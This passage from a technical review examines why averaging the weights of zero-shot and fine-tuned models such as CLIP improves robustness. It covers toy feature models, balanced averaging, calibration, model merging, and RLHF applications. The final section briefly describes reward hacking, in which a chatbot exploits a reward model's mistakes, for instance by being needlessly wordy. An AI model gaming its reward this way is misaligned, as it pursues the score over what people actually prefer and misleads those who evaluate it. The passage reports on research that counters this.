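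| Two shared invariant features, and three spurious ones each that point to "cow" | 2, 3 | 4, 6 | 8, 6 |
| Two shared spurious features that point to "cow", and three invariant ones each | 3, 2 | 6, 4 | 6, 8 |

The first row is a FalseFalseTrue case under weight averaging, even though both models favour the same wrong class. The average is right because the shared invariant features gain weight, and the spurious features do not help. The second row is a TrueTrueFalse case caused by shared spurious features, not by chance.

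A surplus of FalseFalseTrue cases in CLIP could therefore mean that the models wrongly favour different classes, as in the dog example, or that they share more invariant features than spurious ones. Lin and colleagues' theory includes both possibilities, but only the first is spurious feature diversification. Repeating the count with averaged outputs would distinguish them, because any remaining FalseFalseTrue cases would have to come from models wrongly favouring different classes.

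### What the counts say about spurious features

The counts confirm that Wortsman and colleagues' explanation is incomplete, because it covers only pictures that one of the two models gets right. But they don't show that spurious features cause the different errors. Suppose two models each give the true class a logit of 0.4 and give 0.6 to a wrong class picked at random, independently for each model and picture. With 1,000 classes, they would pick the same wrong class on about one picture in a thousand. On the rest, averaging their outputs would leave the true class at 0.4 and each wrong answer at 0.3. Almost every picture would be a FalseFalseTrue case, although neither model uses a spurious feature. Ordinary variation between training runs, which Ramé and colleagues emphasised, could have a milder version of this effect.

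Shifted data may produce more FalseFalseTrue cases simply because there are more joint errors for averaging to correct. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned model is wrong on 18.7% of pictures, so both models can be wrong on at most 18.7%. On ImageNet-A, both could be wrong on as many as 50.2%. The number of corrections per joint error would be a better measure of whether distribution shift makes the two models' mistakes more varied.

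The toy model's gains also come from a different source than CLIP's. In the worked example at p = 0.9, a full count that includes ties shows that only about 0.6 of the 10.8 points gained come from FalseFalseTrue cases. The rest come from split pictures, which made a negative contribution in CLIP on two of the shifted sets.

Part of this mismatch arises because the example assumes each model is wrong only 13.5% of the time. If two models were each wrong 45% of the time, independently, both would be wrong on about 20% of pictures, so FalseFalseTrue cases could be much more common. The losses on split pictures are harder to explain if the two models are evenly matched. Lin and colleagues attribute these losses to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence, which lets its wrong answers dominate the average.

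### Heat maps of what the models use

Lin and colleagues present more direct evidence from heat maps made with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. They say the maps confirm that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models rely on different features and that the averaged model uses a more diverse set.

The maps are weak evidence for this theory. They show which part of a picture affects a network's output, but not which property of that part matters. A dog's shape and its fur occupy the same part of the picture, so a model that relies on shape, the invariant feature, could have nearly the same map as one that relies on fur, the spurious feature. Two models with different maps could also both rely on invariant features, one on the head and the other on the legs. And a few example pictures can't show how often the models differ.

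A more direct test would change one property at a time. Lubana and colleagues define two models as mechanistically similar if they are insensitive to the same changes in the input. To test whether a model uses the background, for example, one replaces the background at random and checks whether the loss rises. If Lin and colleagues' explanation is right, the zero-shot and fine-tuned models should be sensitive to different properties, and FalseFalseTrue cases should be most common on pictures where two such properties mislead at once.

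Lin and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Allen-Zhu and Li, which found that networks with the same architecture and training data learned different features when they started from different random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li proved this for two-layer networks. Their work supports the general assumption but has little bearing on WiSE-FT, where one model is the starting point of the other. Lubana and colleagues cite contrary work, which found that networks trained on the same data often end up with similar biases.

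### Does averaging weights average the features?

Even if the two models use different features, the average of their weights might not preserve both sets. Several studies have tested this by comparing the activations inside the averaged network, layer by layer, with the average of the original networks' activations. (These studies call a layer's activations its "features". One such vector can mix many of the properties that the toy model treats separately.)

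Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied pairs of networks trained on the same task. Write f_ℓ(θ) for the activations in layer ℓ of a network with weights θ. They found that, for linearly connected pairs,

f_ℓ(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ∝ αf_ℓ(θ_A) + (1 − α)f_ℓ(θ_B)

holds closely in nearly every layer. They call this layerwise linear feature connectivity. The two sides pointed in almost the same direction for individual test pictures, while the activations of the two original networks clearly differed from each other. The relation failed for independently trained networks, except when the researchers reordered the neurons of one to match the other's.

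They also prove that if the relation holds exactly and neither network's error rate exceeds ε, no mix of the two has an error rate above 2ε. As with output averaging, the mix is right whenever both networks are right, so it can fail only where at least one of them does. TrueTrueFalse cases would be impossible if the relation held exactly. They make up only about 0.5% of the test sets, which suggests that CLIP comes fairly close to this kind of linearity.

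Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, extended the finding to models fine-tuned from one pre-trained model on different tasks. The averaged network's activations had about the same length, as well as the same direction, as the average of the original models' activations, a property the paper calls cross-task linearity. Longer pre-training strengthened it, while the length of fine-tuning mattered less. *SyMerge* (2024) separately tested a vision transformer, pairing a model fine-tuned on one task with models for seven others, and also found high similarity, even when the two models were weighted equally.

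The 2024 paper also tested whether averaged activations are useful. It averaged two fine-tuned models' activations at one layer and fed the result into the later layers of the pre-trained model. The combined network did well on both models' tasks, whereas with activations from only one model, it did well only on that model's task. This is better evidence than a heat map that an average can retain what both models learned.

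Most of these experiments average two or more fine-tuned models, not a fine-tuned model and its zero-shot original. One experiment in the 2024 paper comes closer to the second case. It takes two points on either side of the pre-trained weights, one a fraction λ of the way towards the fine-tuned weights and the other the same distance in the opposite direction. At λ = 0.4, the average of the activations at these two points matched the pre-trained model's activations fairly well. All three points lie on the line through the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights, but WiSE-FT uses only the part between those weights. The experiment used images from the fine-tuning task, not from a shifted version of it.

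If this linearity extends to WiSE-FT, it supports Lin and colleagues' reading of the FalseFalseTrue cases. A nearly linear average behaves much like output averaging, so most joint corrections would have to come from errors that favour different classes. But the linearity also counts against their account of why weight averaging beats output averaging, because the two methods can't weight features very differently in a nearly linear network. The 2024 paper also found that the two methods' accuracies rise and fall together across sets of three models fine-tuned on ImageNet.

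### When the zero-shot model is weak

The theory also predicts when averaging should fail. In the toy model, averaging a model with one that has many spurious features and no invariant ones gives lower accuracy than the better model alone. A natural test is a task on which CLIP performs poorly without further training.

Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) tested WiSE-FT on two such contrasting benchmarks in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*. DomainNet has pictures of the same kinds of object in several styles, and CLIP classifies them well zero-shot. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on one style and tested it on three others. iWildCam contains camera-trap photographs of wildlife, and its shifted test set comes from places not seen in training. CLIP classifies these photographs very poorly zero-shot.

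Wortsman and colleagues had also tried WiSE-FT on iWildCam in 2021 and got the opposite result. The table gives all the results for shifted data, with an even mix of weights. The DomainNet figures are percentage accuracy. The iWildCam figures are F1 scores out of 100, which combine how many animals of a species a model finds with how often it is right when it names that species.

| Experiment | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged |
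|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, fine-tuned on photographs (2025) | 65.8 | 60.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet, fine-tuned on sketches (2025) | 72.8 | 62.4 | 75.2 |
| iWildCam (2025) | 12.7 | 36.4 | 31.1 |
| iWildCam (2021) | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |

In the 2025 experiments, averaging helped on DomainNet and hurt on iWildCam. The pattern was the same for all seven fine-tuning methods that Aminbeidokhti and colleagues combined with WiSE-FT. The largest loss on iWildCam was with LoRA, a method that restricts fine-tuning to a small set of added parameters. Its score fell from 35.9 to 23.2. (The paper labels the F1 scores differently in the tables with and without averaging, but the zero-shot scores are identical in both, so they are probably the same measure.)

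Aminbeidokhti and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's weak zero-shot performance on iWildCam. On their own, their results fit the prediction about weak partners well. But Wortsman and colleagues started with a zero-shot model that was almost as weak, and averaging still raised the score on shifted data by 6.2 points. Averaging also raised the score on ordinary test data from 52.1 to 55.8, whereas in the 2025 experiment that score fell from 46.5 to 38.6.

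So a weak zero-shot model isn't enough to predict failure. The theory can accommodate both results because, in the toy model, whether averaging helps depends on how many invariant features the weak model has, and even one can be enough. A low F1 score doesn't measure that number. For example, CLIP might have useful features for recognising animals but match them badly to the species names in its captions. Without a way to measure the features beforehand, the theory can't predict which result will occur.

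Fine-tuning could also explain the difference. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained for 20 epochs on iWildCam and chose learning rates from a 1,000-fold range. If their fine-tuned model ended up further from the original CLIP, a loss barrier between the two could make weight averaging fail even if the zero-shot model had many useful features. Averaging the same models' outputs would help distinguish these explanations, because a barrier affects only weight averaging, while a zero-shot model with poor features would harm both weight and output averaging.

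*StarFT* (2025) describes a problem on the same benchmark with a related method, distillation, in which the model being fine-tuned also learns to reproduce some of the zero-shot model's outputs. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ordinary iWildCam pictures was only 8.7%, and copying its scores for the correct class made results on shifted data worse. Leaving those scores out of the training signal avoided the problem. This shows that distilling from a weak zero-shot model can hurt accuracy, but distillation changes how a model trains, so the result doesn't show what happens when two finished models are averaged.

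### Combining more varied models

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also tested diversity within a single training run. They modified Mixout, which repeatedly resets randomly chosen weights to their pre-trained values during fine-tuning. Ordinary Mixout chooses new weights at every step. Keeping each choice for 100 steps increased the disagreement between predictions from different points in training, and keeping choices for longer also improved accuracy on shifted DomainNet pictures.

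This supports the general idea that averaging benefits from variety, although the researchers measured variety in predictions rather than features. Like Ramé and colleagues, they attribute the result to lower covariance, and nothing in the experiment requires distinguishing invariant from spurious features.

In *Robust Zero-Shot Generalization for Open-Vocabulary Action Recognition via Task Arithmetic*, Morandi, Moussadek and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a video-adapted version of CLIP separately on three collections of clips. They added the three resulting weight changes, multiplied by a scaling factor, to the original weights and tested the merged model on a fourth collection. They repeated this with each of the four collections as the test set.

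This simple merge raised the accuracy of the smaller of two networks from 72.5% to 74.9% on a dataset of mostly sports and everyday actions, from 45.0% to 46.3% on one drawn largely from films, and from 47.5% to 52.6% on one of violent events. On the fourth, a large set of YouTube clips, accuracy stayed at 64.9%. The larger network showed the same pattern, with a gain of ten percentage points on violent events. Judging by class names, the violent-events dataset was also the least similar to the original model's training data.

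We would expect these gains if models trained on different data contribute different features to the merge. But the merged model also drew on far more training video than the original, so it may just have learned more about human actions. Morandi and colleagues chose the scaling factor by accuracy on validation clips from the test collection, which probably makes the gains somewhat larger than they would be on unfamiliar data. They don't report which clips the individual models got right, so we can't tell how many of the gains were FalseFalseTrue cases.

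## Balanced averaging: the fix the theory suggested

In the toy examples so far, both models have logits of the same size. If one model's logits are much larger, that model determines most of the average's predictions and the other model's features have little effect. Lin and colleagues found signs of this imbalance between fine-tuned and zero-shot CLIP, and designed balanced averaging (BANG) to correct it.

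### Unequal scales in the toy model

In the earlier example, two models each have two invariant and three spurious features, none of them shared. Multiplying both the second model's mask and its classifier by a number λ multiplies all its logits by λ², because the logits are products of the two. The model's predictions stay the same, because the highest logit is still the highest. But in the average of the two models' weights, each of its features now counts λ² times as much as one of the first model's.

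Suppose the picture shows a dog, and let L₁ and L₂ be the leads of "dog" over "cow" in the two models before scaling. The lead in the averaged model is then proportional to

L₁ + λ²·L₂.

As before, each model's lead lies between −1 and 5. If L₂ is −1, the picture is classified correctly only if the first model's lead is larger than λ², which is impossible once λ exceeds √5. If L₂ is positive, the first model can't make the classification wrong, because it subtracts at most 1. So above √5 the second model determines the result in every case except its own ties.

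From the earlier count, a single model favours "cow" with probability p³/27 and has "dog" and "cow" tied with probability p³/9. If the second model favours "cow", the average fails. If the second model is tied, the average fails when the first model favours "cow", and half the time when the first model is tied as well. Doubling everything to include "camel" gives

accuracy of the unbalanced average = 1 − 2p³/27 − 5p⁶/243.

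At p = 0.9 this is 0.935, compared with 0.973 for the balanced average and 0.865 for one model. Imbalance therefore removes about a third of the gain from averaging. By Proposition 4 in the paper, the loss is more than 34p³/729, or 3.4 points here, and the exact loss is 3.8 points.

The same count works for smaller values of λ.

| λ² | Accuracy of the average at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| between 1 and 2 | 0.973 |
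| between 2 and 3 | 0.960 |
| between 3 and 4 | 0.946 |
| between 4 and 5 | 0.939 |
| above 5 | 0.935 |

A mild imbalance does no harm in this example, and most of the harm occurs by the time λ² reaches 4. The gain remaining beyond √5 comes entirely from breaking ties. Exact ties exist only because the toy model counts features in whole numbers, so a real network might lose more.

The example also assumes that the two models are equally good, which zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP are not. Lin and colleagues illustrate WiSE-FT in an appendix with a zero-shot model that has two invariant and four spurious features and a fine-tuned model that has one invariant and six spurious ones. None are shared, and p is again 0.9. The ratio t, which determines accuracy in the general formula, is 1.20 for the zero-shot model, 0.65 for the fine-tuned one (the paper prints 0.97) and 1.26 for their average. If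 we multiply the fine-tuned model's logits by s, the average has

t = (2.4 + 1.6s)/√(4 + 6s²).

This falls to 1.06 at s = 2 and 0.84 at s = 5. Once s exceeds roughly 1.3, the average is worse than the zero-shot model alone. The highest value of t is 1.37, at s = 0.44, so equal weighting isn't ideal either, because a less reliable model's features should count for less.

### How overconfident the fine-tuned model is

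A model converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. A model with logits of 2, 1 and 1 has a confidence of 0.58. Multiplying the logits by five raises its confidence to 0.99 without changing its answer or its accuracy. A model is calibrated if its average confidence matches its accuracy, and overconfident if its average confidence is higher.

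Fine-tuned CLIP classifies about 37% of ImageNet-A images correctly, but its average confidence on them is above 70%. The zero-shot model is well calibrated by comparison. Lin and colleagues found the fine-tuned model overconfident on the other shifted datasets too.

*Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) traces overconfidence to training, where a network large enough to memorise its training examples can keep lowering the training loss by enlarging its weights. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) measures how far CLIP's logits have moved from those of the original model at every epoch of fine-tuning. Accuracy on the training classes levelled off while the logits kept moving, and calibration got worse.

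High confidence alone doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model has a larger scale in the toy model's sense, because a model can be confidently wrong when several of its spurious features happen to favour the same wrong class. Fine-tuning also adds a change to the original weights, whereas the toy model multiplies all of them by λ. Proposition 4 is therefore an analogy for what happens in CLIP, and experiments have to show whether the remedy works.

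### Calibrating two models before averaging their outputs

Kumar and colleagues had already made the argument about scale for output averaging. If we multiply one model's logits by a large enough number, averaging its outputs with another model's gives the same predictions as the first model alone. They also point out that miscalibration does no harm as long as both models are miscalibrated by the same amount.

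Balanced averaging divides each model's logits by a number called a temperature, chosen so that the model's average confidence on held-out ordinary data equals its accuracy there. It then averages the two models' probabilities. The paper proves that if two models are calibrated, their outputs are independent given the true class, and all classes are equally common, then adding their logits gives the lowest error rate of any way to combine them. This proof covers only ordinary data. The method averages probabilities instead because this was a little more reliable on shifted data.

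Each test pair consisted of a standard model and one that copes better with shift, such as zero-shot CLIP. Across 11 natural shifts, mean accuracy on the shifted data was 65.2% for the standard models, 72.3% for the robust ones and 74.5% for the calibrated averages. Across a larger group of 14 datasets, calibration raised the averages' accuracy on shifted data from 73.1% to 74.7%. Choosing the mixing weights by accuracy on ordinary data gave only 72.1%, presumably because that accuracy overstates how well the standard model handles shift.

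In the three additional datasets, a spurious feature favours the wrong class under shift. The calibrated average did worse than the robust model on these datasets (the published means imply about 75% against 83%). Balance can't help when the spurious features are misleading, a limit the toy model shares.

Calibration on ordinary data carries over only partly to shifted data. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 1.6% on ordinary data to 11.3% on shifted data for the standard models, and from 2.3% to 6.8% for the robust models, so some imbalance remained. Lin and colleagues saw the same with CLIP. After they calibrated the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, its confidence on ImageNet-A was still above 60%, while its accuracy was below 40%.

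Weight averaging adds another difficulty, because a temperature affects only the final logits, while WiSE-FT mixes the weights of every layer. Lin and colleagues therefore try to prevent overconfidence during fine-tuning instead of correcting it afterwards.

### Fine-tuning for a less confident model

BANG changes only the fine-tuning step of WiSE-FT. It fine-tunes the zero-shot model with label smoothing, Mixup or both, and then averages the result with the zero-shot weights as usual.

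Label smoothing changes the training targets, which are normally 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. With a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the correct class is 0.9, and the other classes share the remaining 0.1 equally. With ordinary targets, the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows, but with smoothed targets it is lowest at a finite gap and rises beyond it. For 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, that gap is ln(0.9 × 999/0.1), or about 9.1.

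Mixup creates new training examples by blending pairs of pictures and their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% dog and 30% cow has a target of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cow", so training penalizes a model for being certain of either answer. Unlike label smoothing, Mixup also changes the pictures.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP on ImageNet for ten epochs, with a batch size of 512 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, as in the original WiSE-FT experiments. They tried four smoothing strengths, from 0.05 to 0.20, and left Mixup at the default settings of a standard software library. Both techniques reduced overconfidence on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. The table gives the accuracy of the averaged models in per cent.

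| Test set | WiSE-FT | BANG, smoothing | BANG, Mixup | BANG, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 78.7 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 53.9 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| ObjectNet | 57.3 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 52.2 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 63.0 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 64.9 |

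Using both techniques raises the mean on shifted data by 1.9 points. The strength of smoothing makes little difference when Mixup is also on, since all four settings give 64.8% or 64.9%. (The paper gives the smoothing in its main results as 0.10, but the last column matches the detailed results for 0.05.)

The improvement is very uneven. The five gains in the last column add up to 9.8 points, and 6.0 of those come from ImageNet-A. The mean gain on the other four sets is just under one point. Under the theory, we would expect a large gain on ImageNet-A because the fine-tuned model is so overconfident there. These results come from a single CLIP network fine-tuned on a single dataset, with one figure for each setting and no error bars.

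### Is better balance the reason?

Mixup improves the fine-tuned model even without averaging, which makes the results hard to interpret. The table shows how many points of accuracy Mixup adds to the fine-tuned model and to its average with the zero-shot model.

| Test set | Fine-tuned model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +1.7 | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-R | +0.8 | +0.8 |
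| ImageNet Sketch | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| ObjectNet | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| ImageNet-A | +7.0 | +5.7 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | +3.0 | +1.7 |

The fine-tuned model improves from 53.8% to 56.8% on shifted data, a larger gain than the averaged model's, and it improves most on ImageNet-A. A better fine-tuned model could therefore explain both the size of BANG's improvement and where it occurs.

Lin and colleagues recognise the problem and offer several pieces of evidence that balance matters too. They fine-tuned CLIP with random flips, rotations or colour changes, none of which reduced its overconfidence. After averaging, these models scored 63.1%, 63.1% and 63.4% on shifted data, hardly better than WiSE-FT. But the three techniques also did little for the fine-tuned model before averaging, which scored 53.3%, 53.3% and 54.2%. The comparison rules out the idea that any change to the training pictures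 would work as well as Mixup, but Mixup could still work by producing a better fine-tuned model.

A more informative check uses many ordinary fine-tuned models. Lin and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and the learning-rate schedule, averaged each resulting model with zero-shot CLIP, and plotted the average's accuracy on shifted data against the fine-tuned model's. The points followed a curve, and BANG lay above it, so BANG does better than we would expect from the accuracy of its fine-tuned model. This is good evidence as long as some of the ordinary models are about as accurate under shift as the Mixup model, because otherwise the curve has to be extended beyond the data.

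They also looked at pictures that the zero-shot model gets right and the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Under WiSE-FT, the fine-tuned model typically favours its wrong answer by more than the zero-shot model favours the right one. With BANG, the reverse is true on average. The pictures in this group that the averaged model gets right make up 10.6% of all shifted pictures under WiSE-FT and 13.4% with BANG. This 2.8-point increase is larger than the overall gain of 1.9 points, so the averaged model must get fewer of the other pictures right. BANG seems to transfer influence from the fine-tuned model to the zero-shot one.

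The results for label smoothing alone are the clearest evidence for balance, although the paper doesn't highlight them. With a smoothing of 0.05 or 0.20, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse on shifted data than without smoothing (53.6% and 53.7%, against 53.8%). The averaged model still did better (63.6% and 63.4%, against 63.0%), so a more accurate fine-tuned model can't explain the gain. But the gain is only about half a point, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much of it is chance.

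### What rescaling the fine-tuned model shows

If the fine-tuned model's scale is the problem, reducing that scale directly should help. Lin and colleagues tried this in two ways on an ordinary fine-tuned model, with no label smoothing or Mixup.

They first reduced the fine-tuned model's share in the last layer only, trying shares from 0.2 to 0.5 and keeping the best for each shifted set. Mean accuracy was 63.0%, the same as for WiSE-FT. They attribute this to the remaining imbalance in the other layers. But in their toy model, changing the last layer is enough when the two models share no features. Each of the second model's features counts λ² times because its mask and its classifier are both too large by a factor of λ, and shrinking the classifier far enough offsets both. With λ² = 5, a share of 0.2 would restore the accuracy to 0.973. The real network behaves differently, perhaps because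 CLIP's fine-tuned last layer is so similar to the original that the proportions make little difference.

They then reduced the fine-tuned model's share in the whole network, which raised the mean to 64.1%. They describe this as scaling down the fine-tuned model to reduce its overconfidence, but their formula is the WiSE-FT formula with a different mixing coefficient α. They again chose α separately for each shifted set, which requires labelled examples from that set. Wortsman and colleagues obtained at best 63.5% with one coefficient for all five sets.

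Plain WiSE-FT can therefore achieve part of BANG's benefit by giving the fine-tuned model less weight. BANG's 64.9% is still 0.8 points higher than WiSE-FT's 64.1%, even though WiSE-FT's coefficient was fitted to each test set. The rest of the benefit could come from Mixup's better fine-tuned model, from a kind of balance that no single coefficient provides, or from both.

### When overconfident models merge better

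Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about label smoothing. They fine-tuned copies of CLIP on eight separate tasks, including recognizing car models, textures, traffic signs and handwritten digits, then merged them into one model for all eight. Label smoothing of 0.1 left the accuracy of the separate models unchanged, at about 90%. But the merged model's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 51.0% when they added up the eight scaled weight changes, and from 83.3% to 60.7% when they used a more elaborate method.

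The damage grew steadily with the strength of smoothing. A smoothing of 0.01 made the separate models well calibrated, but they merged less well than overconfident ones. Yoshida and colleagues therefore recommend merging overconfident models and calibrating the result afterwards. When the models aren't confident enough, the team trains each one briefly on unlabelled pictures to reproduce its own predictions with higher confidence. This raised the two merged accuracies from 51.0% to 63.6% and from 60.7% to 81.5%.

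The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks are so different. All eight of these models had been smoothed in the same way, so smoothing had no imbalance in confidence to correct. It still made the models less confident, which reduced the lead of each model's top class over the others and made it easier for changes from the other seven models to overturn its answers. The tests also used ordinary data for each task, where it is best to keep the fine-tuned model's own answers.

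BANG's results on ImageNet show the same drawback. Mixup raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 83.0%, but averaging that model with the zero-shot model lowered accuracy to 81.5%. Without Mixup, averaging had raised accuracy slightly. Lower confidence seems to reduce a model's influence on the average. Reducing the fine-tuned model's influence helps on most of the shifted sets, where the zero-shot model is better, but hurts on ImageNet, where the zero-shot model is much worse.

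Yoshida and colleagues do, however, support the reasoning behind Proposition 4 on differences in scale. Fine-tuning with a learning rate ten times higher produced weight changes five to seven times as long. When one of the eight models had one of these longer changes, accuracy after simple addition fell from 70.4% to 63.6%. They explain that if two changes are perpendicular and one is five times as long as the other, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the longer change and only 0.20 with the shorter, so the merged model behaves almost entirely like the model with the longer change.

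They advise shrinking the longer weight change instead of stretching the shorter one. Shrinking left a fine-tuned model about as accurate as before over a wide range, and sometimes improved it, while stretching made it worse. Shrinking the longer change, with a short round of training to repair any damage, brought the merged model's accuracy back to 70.0%. WiSE-FT has only one weight change, and shrinking it amounts to choosing a smaller mixing coefficient.

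### Other ways to set the balance

A single fixed coefficient for the whole network is a crude control, and later methods refine it in different ways. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (2024) sets the balance separately for each test picture. It collects the training pictures that the fine-tuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong. On test pictures that resemble these, the fine-tuned model tends to be more accurate and the zero-shot model less accurate. The method therefore averages the two models' outputs with weights that depend on the test picture's distance from the collection. This addresses the problem that the best balance varies from picture to picture, but it requires running both networks.

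Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' method, MonoSoup, instead balances two parts of the weight change. It splits each layer's change into a few strong directions and many weak ones, and scales the two parts separately. It calculates the scaling factors from the change itself, without using data or the model's confidence. Removing the weak directions lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, even when the strong directions retained 95% of the change's squared size. Across CLIP models, MonoSoup improved mean accuracy on shifted data by about 1% over the strongest alternative, and by up to 8% for initially weak fine-tuned models.

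A different approach is to make the fine-tuned model so robust that averaging adds little. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a fine-tuning method whose models reach 63.2% on shifted data without averaging. Averaging them with the original weights adds only 0.3 points. An earlier fine-tuning method, FLYP, reached 62.3% with averaging, so improving the fine-tuning method helped more than averaging here.

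## Uses and tests of the idea in language models

Lin, Tan and colleagues built their toy model for image classifiers, but two groups have since used it to explain weight averaging in language models. Both worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write responses that people prefer.

### Skills lost in preference training

RLHF can damage skills a model learned earlier, such as translation. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce it by averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF. Three of them had also worked on the original theory.

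The researchers first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to follow instructions. In each of ten later rounds, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a separate reward model scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. As the reward rose over these rounds, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation fell. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

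Averaging recovered some of these skills but lost some reward. Alternatives such as stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added parameters did the same, but averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them. It also beat replay, which mixes pre-training text into RLHF, on two of the three kinds of task, even when replay used four times as much pre-training text as RLHF data.

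### From one task to two

The original toy model has one task and shifting data, whereas the alignment tax involves two tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore give each model n features for its own task, of which the two models share n_o. There are no invariant features, and each feature breaks with probability p. If the tasks have no classes in common, averaging changes nothing, because neither model's features say anything about the other's classes. If the tasks have the same classes, the average has

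t = √2 · (1 − p)n/√(n + n_o),

compared with (1 − p)√n for one model. They conclude that averaging helps more when the tasks are similar, and less when the models share many features.

This is the formula for averaging outputs, although the paper defines its average by weights. Weight averaging counts a shared feature four times, which gives

t = √2 · (1 − p)(n + n_o)/√(n + 7n_o).

The table shows t for each kind of average, divided by t for one model.

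| Share of features in common | Averaged outputs | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| A quarter | 1.26 | 1.07 |
| Half | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Three quarters | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this version of the theory, the gain from weight averaging disappears once the models share half their features. A model begins RLHF with all the features it had before, so the versions before and after RLHF probably share far more than half. The theory therefore predicts almost no benefit from the method it is meant to explain. Adding shared invariant features could restore the benefit, but part of it would then come from those shared features rather than from diversity.

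### A different ratio for each group of layers

The formula describes a model with a single layer of features, while OpenLLaMA-3B has 26 transformer layers, so Lin and colleagues extend the argument by analogy. Early layers capture basic features, such as good representations of words, which help with both the reward and the older skills. The two tasks should therefore be more similar in the early layers, and averaging those layers should help more than averaging later ones.

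"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" tests the idea by dividing a model's layers into three groups and averaging one group at a time with their pre-RLHF weights, leaving the other two at their post-RLHF weights. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the scores on older skills. The result also held for two other training methods.

The prediction succeeded, but other explanations would fit too. The researchers inferred task similarity from layer position and did not measure any features. If RLHF had changed the early layers in ways that helped neither task, moving those layers back towards their old weights would also have improved performance on both.

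Heterogeneous model averaging gives each group of layers its own mixing ratio. It fixes the mean of the ratios, then adjusts them so that the averaged model assigns high probability to the RLHF model's best-scoring responses. The theory is a reason to let the ratios differ, but it doesn't determine their values. Using six or nine groups worked slightly less well than using three, probably because the extra ratios overfitted the reward.

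The table gives results for two models with about seven billion parameters. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged the model's response better than its own.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| with layer-wise averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
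| with layer-wise averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, though some by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, and the table has no error bars. It also compares layer-wise averaging with no averaging, so it can't show that separate ratios are better than a single ratio. In other experiments, separate ratios consistently gave a better trade-off between reward and older skills than a single ratio did.

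### Reward models trained on wrong labels

The reward model in RLHF is a fine-tuned language model that learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. A chatbot trained to get high scores from it may learn to exploit its mistakes, for example by being needlessly wordy. This problem is called reward hacking.

In *WARM* (short for "weight averaged reward models"), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pre-trained model, varying the data order and training settings, and averaged their weights. The task was to judge summaries of Reddit posts.

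One experiment swapped 25% of the training labels, so that the worse summary counted as the better one, and compared averaging two reward models' weights with averaging their outputs. The weight-averaged model reproduced far fewer of the swapped labels. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, at least as accurate on new pairs of the same kind, and up to about two percentage points more accurate on summaries from other language models.

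Ramé and colleagues explain the result with a simplified version of the original toy model, with two classes and features that never break. Let q be the probability that a training run learns a particular feature. Over many runs, averaging outputs gives that feature a weight of q. Averaging weights gives it q², by the same multiplication that makes a shared feature count four times. If 90% of runs learn a feature, it gets a weight of 0.9 from averaging outputs and 0.81 from averaging weights. If 10% learn it, the values are 0.1 and 0.01. For a network with L layers, they suggest that averaging weights would give the feature a weight of q to the power L.

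They argue that each run memorises wrong labels using incidental details that other runs are unlikely to pick up, and that averaging weights almost removes those details. This is plausible, but the toy model contains no wrong labels, and the experiment didn't identify the details that each run used. The weight-averaged model also fitted the correct training labels less closely, so anything that reduces fitting in general could have produced a similar pattern.

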